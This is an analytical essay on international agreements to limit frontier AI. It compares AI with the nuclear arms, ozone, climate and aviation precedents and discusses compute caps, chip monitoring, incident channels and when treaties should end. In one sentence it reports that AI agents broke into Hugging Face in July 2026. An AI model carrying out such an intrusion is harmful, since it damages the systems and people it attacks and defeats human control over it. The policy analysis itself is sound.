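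The ozone comparison came up on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2024, when Tom Dlal marked the anniversary of the Montreal Protocol. One commenter called ozone a poor guide to AI because it was an exceptionally easy problem, since few factories made CFCs and there was a simple technical replacement. The reply was that AI is also concentrated, with only a handful of companies, then all in one country, making the most capable models. Concentration does make it easier to know who would have to stop. But CFCs were a tiny part of DuPont's business, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides AI and have no safer product that does the same job.

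Governments could still copy the ozone treaty's method. Mostafa Tolba, who brokered the treaty, called it a "start and strengthen" agreement, according to The New Indian Express' *Climate action whose time is here*. Governments began with limited cuts and accepted harder ones as they gained confidence. They agreed in Montreal to cut CFCs by 50 per cent and, three years later in London, to phase them out completely. Starting gently did little harm because ozone loss builds up over decades. It would be riskier with AI, which can change a great deal in three years.

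Climate is the better match for the economic side of AI. Fickling (2023) observed in *A 36-year-old treaty is slowing the Arctic meltdown* that industry used CFCs and related gases in a handful of niche applications, whereas fossil fuels are used throughout the economy. AI is also spreading throughout the economy. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* adds that the costs of limiting either danger fall unevenly, so poorer countries need help. It suggests that more states might join an AI treaty like the Paris Agreement, which lets each set its own goal, than one like the Kyoto Protocol. It also concedes that China and the United States may be less willing to restrain themselves on AI, because they are competing to lead in it. A single AI model might also do enormous harm at once, whereas each tonne of carbon dioxide adds a little to the damage.

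*Look to the Skies*, a Regroup Playbook newsletter essay, prefers aviation to any of these cases as a precedent. Aviation is part of daily life, as AI now is, and its rules have lasted from propeller planes to jets that land themselves. When bad data disrupted American air traffic control in autumn 2026, controllers used standing procedures to land more than 3,500 planes safely. A country can refuse to let an unsafe plane land, which gives airlines a strong reason to follow common rules, but it has much less power over an AI model that runs in a foreign data centre or that its citizens have already downloaded.

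The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* uses the rules for how states behave in cyberspace as its precedent. UN experts first met in 2004 and took until 2015 to produce 11 voluntary norms, such as not attacking critical infrastructure. The article concludes that such norms are possible only when the main adversaries take part, and that AI changes too fast for a process that takes a decade. People who reject arms control, ozone and climate agreements as precedents are right that speed, private ownership and ease of copying set AI apart. But the article's proposals still include a scientific panel like the climate one and nuclear-style inspections for the most capable systems.

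### AI on the six features

The features introduced at the start allow a more detailed comparison.

| Feature | Nuclear arms | Ozone | Climate | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parties | Two at first | A few producers, then every country | Dozens of large emitters | Two leaders, with others further behind |
| Visibility of harm | Two destroyed cities | A hole that scientists could measure | Slow and delayed | Accidents are visible, but people dispute the worst dangers |
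| Cost of restraint | Security, if the rival cheats | Small | Large | Growth and possibly security |
| Substitutes | Underground tests, protected missiles | Likely at first, then available | Partial, and getting cheaper | Existing models for many uses, but nothing that preserves a lead |
| Verifiability | Silos from space, warheads only by inspection | National reports and air samples | National reports with light review | Large groups of chips perhaps, software hardly |
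| Who gains from the activity | Armed forces and arms makers | A few industries | Whole populations | Companies, armed forces and the public |

The number of leaders in AI may not stay small. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing limits elsewhere, they expect the next country would catch up within a couple of years.

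Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites a database that lists 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. This count gives little idea of how likely a catastrophe is, and Hatz reports that governments have no consensus on AI risks comparable to the one after Hiroshima.

Scher and colleagues admit that their proposal would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, and would hurt industry and financial markets. It would still allow existing models and specialised systems such as self-driving cars, so many users would have a substitute for the forbidden models, but a government that wants to stay ahead of its rival would not.

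Verification is a dominant concern in the works Hatz reviewed. Because software is easy to hide and alter, several of them propose monitoring chips instead. The benefits of AI already reach far beyond the countries that make it. Chinese models that anyone can download run applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America, according to The Indian Express.

An AI agreement therefore faces two of the largest obstacles from the older cases, fear of an armed rival and a high economic cost. Its main advantage is that only two countries need to agree at first. How much each matters depends on what the agreement requires governments to do.

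### Incident notices and human control of nuclear launch

The nearest precedent for an AI incident channel is the 1971 American–Soviet agreement to report accidents that might set off a nuclear weapon. Like that agreement, an AI incident channel does not limit what either side can build, which made it a natural place for the current talks to begin.

The analogy doesn't hold for ownership, because each superpower controlled its own nuclear weapons, whereas an AI accident may start inside a private company. The channel therefore depends on domestic reporting rules. One work in Hatz's review draws on nuclear power and aviation to suggest that AI developers should decide in advance which events they must report.

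In Lima in 2024, the American and Chinese presidents endorsed keeping humans in charge of nuclear launch. This most resembles the ABM Treaty, under which rivals gave up something neither valued highly. But compliance is harder to verify, because satellites that could photograph a forbidden radar cannot see inside a command system.

In that respect the agreement is closer to the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors. Governments have less reason to cheat on this agreement, though, because an automatic launch system would also endanger the country that built it. This comes close to what Kenneth Oye called harmony, unless a government fears that an attack could kill its leaders before they can respond.

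Technical help might reduce that fear, but complex safeguards are hard to share. A study of American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China, summarised by Hatz, found that sharing them takes a lot of trust because each side risks exposing sensitive information. China and the United States could probably discuss general methods for keeping officers in control, but they are unlikely to show each other their command software.

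Broader declarations can attract many countries without including the most important ones. In September 2026, Finland and Norway led a declaration at the UN that AI should stay under human "direction, oversight and control". More than 30 countries backed it, according to Regroup Playbook. The Indian Express noted that the United States and China did not sign.

### Keeping dangerous models from non-state groups

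Washington and Beijing would both be safer if terrorists and criminals could not use AI to design germs or shut down hospitals. The Non-Proliferation Treaty served a similar interest shared by the United States and the Soviet Union. In Hatz's summary, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only after the two countries were vulnerable to each other and saw that both would gain by limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. They doubt that the leading AI powers share such a view yet. An agreement about non-state groups may be less demanding, because those groups threaten both countries regardless of which one leads in AI.

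AI stops resembling nuclear weapons once someone has trained the model. A group that steals a bomb design still needs uranium or plutonium, which takes large plants to produce. A trained model is a file of weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The file can be copied at almost no cost, and a government cannot recall it after someone has published it. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues, who favour controlling chips, concede that this danger has no direct nuclear parallel. Secrecy offers limited protection, since Soviet spies obtained designs even from the wartime bomb project.

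The two governments also have conflicting interests. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, which wins users abroad and fits China's case for shared development. A ban on publishing capable models would hurt them more than the American companies that keep their best models private. The two governments might agree more easily on a narrow rule, such as a ban on publishing models that can help a beginner make a biological weapon. They would still have to agree on how to test for that ability, and soon. McNamara points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty took about 25 years to negotiate and bring into force.

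### Sharing access with poorer countries

The ozone treaty and the nuclear bargain are both precedents for shared access. The ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund shows how rich countries can pay for others to join. The nuclear bargain is closer to what developing countries want from AI, because it offered them the technology itself. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines five security agreements and finds that the international nuclear and chemical weapons agencies both help their members with peaceful uses. The "Chips for Peace" proposal, described by Hatz, would apply this approach to AI. Its members would regulate their own developers and share the benefits widely, but restrict supplies to states that stayed out.

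Peaceful help can also spread the danger. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. AI chips supplied for peaceful use carry a similar risk.

Donors also have less reason to pay than they had under the ozone treaty, when growth in China and India could have cancelled out the donors' own cuts. Very few poorer countries could build a frontier AI model soon, so the leading powers gain little safety by paying them to hold back. The United States and China gain customers and allies by offering access, and each can pursue those without an agreement with the other.

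### A cap on training compute

Under a cap on training, the leading powers would have to slow themselves down. Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, have drafted a treaty that would forbid anyone to train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. For further training of existing models, the cap would be 10²³. An executive council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement. The cap is strict enough to rule out training a model like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

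SALT I is the nearest precedent for a cap on the operations used to train a model, because it also limited something countable as a proxy for the danger itself. It limited missile launchers, and both superpowers then put more warheads on each one. AI developers could respond to a cap in a similar way, by training more capable models with the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, too few even to require monitoring. They therefore propose also banning research that makes frontier training more efficient, which goes well beyond anything in SALT.

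AI also differs from nuclear weapons in how much a lead matters. Once each superpower could survive an attack and strike back, a few extra launchers changed little. But a government may believe that a short lead in AI would keep growing.

Scott Barrett's model of environmental treaties can show why this matters. Suppose each of two powers can hold back, which gives both a benefit of *b* = 1 and costs the one holding back *c* = 1.5. If both hold back, each gets 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. If one stops, the other would get 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 by continuing alone, so it stops too and both get nothing. Each therefore prefers to keep the agreement, and each one's threat to stop if the other does is believable, unlike in the treaty with 100 members.

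Suppose the power that breaks the agreement also gains *g* from the lead it wins before the other reacts. Breaking the agreement is worth *g* and keeping it is worth 0.5, so the agreement fails once *g* exceeds 0.5. If each month without a response adds 0.1 to *g*, the agreement holds as long as the other side responds within five months. If faster progress raises that to 0.25 a month, the limit falls to two months.

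Barrett's model also assumes that each country's restraint does some good whatever the others do. Scher and colleagues believe that a single superintelligent system, built anywhere, could kill everyone. If so, restraint by two powers only delays the danger while a third goes ahead. Their draft agreement would deny AI chips to countries that don't join, and its members could go beyond sanctions and disrupt a project that threatened them. The ozone treaty went no further than trade restrictions, which are much less likely to start a war.

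### Checking compute without exposing secrets

A quick response to cheating depends on good monitoring, which faces the same problem Coe and Vaynman describe. Inspectors may have to see so much to catch a cheat that neither side will let them in.

Scher and colleagues would start by finding the chips. Very few companies can make the most advanced ones, so governments could track new chips from the factory and search for older ones through sales records, power use, intelligence and surprise inspections. This would expose the location and size of data centres, though for many of them this information is already public.

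Checking what the chips are doing is more intrusive. Inspectors would have to tell whether a data centre was training a new model or running an existing one. At first this would require continuous physical access, which might let them see customers' data, military work or the weights of a private model. They would also check that permitted training used only approved methods, and a company's training methods are among its most valuable secrets.

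The Americans devised a factory sensor for the INF Treaty that limited what inspectors learned, showing them only whether a missile was a banned one. A tamper-resistant part inside an AI chip might similarly report only whether the chip had been used in a large training run. Such devices are at an early stage, according to Scher and colleagues, and inspectors would still have to find the chips first.

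The cap determines how hard that search would be. The draft treaty would ban any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their rated speed, they would reach 10²² operations in about 15 days but would need four years to reach 10²⁴. About 260 chips could reach 10²⁴ in 90 days and would cost roughly $8 million. They would fit in one large room, which is far easier to hide than a missile silo.

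A cap of 10²⁶ operations would be easier to enforce, because a cheat would need about 26,000 such chips to break it in 90 days, but it would also allow much more capable models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found that proposals for international agreements set their main thresholds anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Nobody can show which threshold is right, because nobody knows at what point models become dangerous.

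Past efforts to verify weapons agreements offer mixed lessons for AI. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a verification plan for biological weapons partly to protect companies' proprietary information. They expect governments to accept more openness about AI if those governments think the danger is greater. They also note that an Iranian opposition group, not inspectors, exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002. Scher's team likewise counts on whistleblowers and interviews with researchers, which would probably work less well in China, where speaking out is more dangerous. Baker, whose study Hatz reviews, is more hopeful and argues that governments could make AI no harder to verify than nuclear arms were if they concentrate on chips and develop verification methods early.

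That seems plausible for very large clusters. Governments could probably count the chips in them without learning much else, but they cannot yet confirm what the chips are doing without seeing information that companies and armed forces want to keep secret.

### Objections to a cap, and how it would end

Critics of a cap also worry that an authoritarian government could misuse the powers needed to enforce it, which include monitoring data centres and keeping track of AI researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that a superintelligence controlled by a few company leaders would concentrate power even more. This reply is strong only for people who expect superintelligence soon.

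A training cap would also do little about models that already exist. The drafters warned in 2025 that governments had to act before anyone trained a dangerous system. In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face using models that OpenAI had already trained. To prevent a repeat, governments would have to control how companies run their models as well as how they train new ones. Scher's team concedes that controlling both would be more intrusive.

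Scholefield and colleagues propose a milder arrangement, in which AI safety institutes would audit models above a compute threshold and could pause the development of any model whose risk they found unacceptable. This would let useful work continue, but it depends on tests that are still immature. The British institute has said its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

Governments would also want to know how the limits would end. Finke examined agreements on arms, climate and ozone and found that none defined the conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse. They mostly set rules for a state that wants to leave. He assumes that NATO's members and China have signed an agreement limiting compute, and asks when they should raise the limit.

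A good test for raising the limit would track the danger and be easy to check, but these aims conflict. An expiry date is easy to check, but AI may still be unsafe on that date. Progress in safety research is a better guide to the danger, but experts disagree about how to measure that progress. If the test were a period without AI accidents, someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an accident.

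Finke recommends a term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If members could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A member could leave earlier because of "extraordinary events", with four months' notice, compared with six under the ABM Treaty. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long, so members could leave before a newcomer finished building one.

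Under James Fearon's theory of bargaining, the short duration is an advantage, because governments have less reason to hold out over terms that last five years than over terms that last for decades. But a fixed end date weakens a self-enforcing agreement. In the last round, neither side has any future cooperation to lose, so each expects the other to race, and that weakens the reason for restraint in the round before. Finke expects developers who were confident of the end date to use the time to prepare. The possible extension helps, but a government that wanted to race could refuse it. The United States and Russia extended New START once, for five years, and then let it lapse.

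Finke acknowledges that a fixed compute limit would not stop progress during those five years either, because developers would keep getting more from each operation.

### The limits of comparing three cases

The draft treaty by Scher's team cites older agreements, including a ban on blinding laser weapons, as precedents for its provisions, but only as evidence that similar measures are politically possible, not that they would work for AI. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on such a treaty, the speaker said governments had done similar things "to some extent" and warned the audience not to think of the plan as normal.

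Nuclear arms, ozone and climate differ in too many ways at once for us to tell which difference mattered. The ozone treaty has worked better than the climate agreements, but it also involved trade penalties, cheaper cuts, better substitutes and fewer industries. Any of these could explain its success, alone or together. Even if each of the six features in the table could take only two values, there would be 64 combinations, and three cases cover at most three. AI's combination differs from all three.

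The choice of cases also adds a bias, because people study these negotiations for their fame, and dangers that governments never tried to limit leave few records. Historians also cannot rerun events to see what would have happened under a different treaty. Several of the writers in Hatz's review acknowledge this problem.

Comparing one case at different times gives better evidence for the value of monitoring and money than comparing arms control with the ozone treaty, because fewer other things change. The missile freeze that failed in 1964 succeeded in 1972, after satellites had improved. China and India joined the ozone treaty only after it had a fund. But other things changed in those years too, since the Soviet arsenal had nearly caught up with the American one by 1972, and the ozone treaty's trade restrictions had begun to take effect by 1991.

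AI is also changing while people study it. The early works in Hatz's review mostly studied the 1940s, when scientists were still trying to warn governments about the bomb. More recent ones focus on the later treaties and inspectors. Hatz suggests that the part of nuclear history most relevant to AI may be changing faster than researchers can finish their studies.
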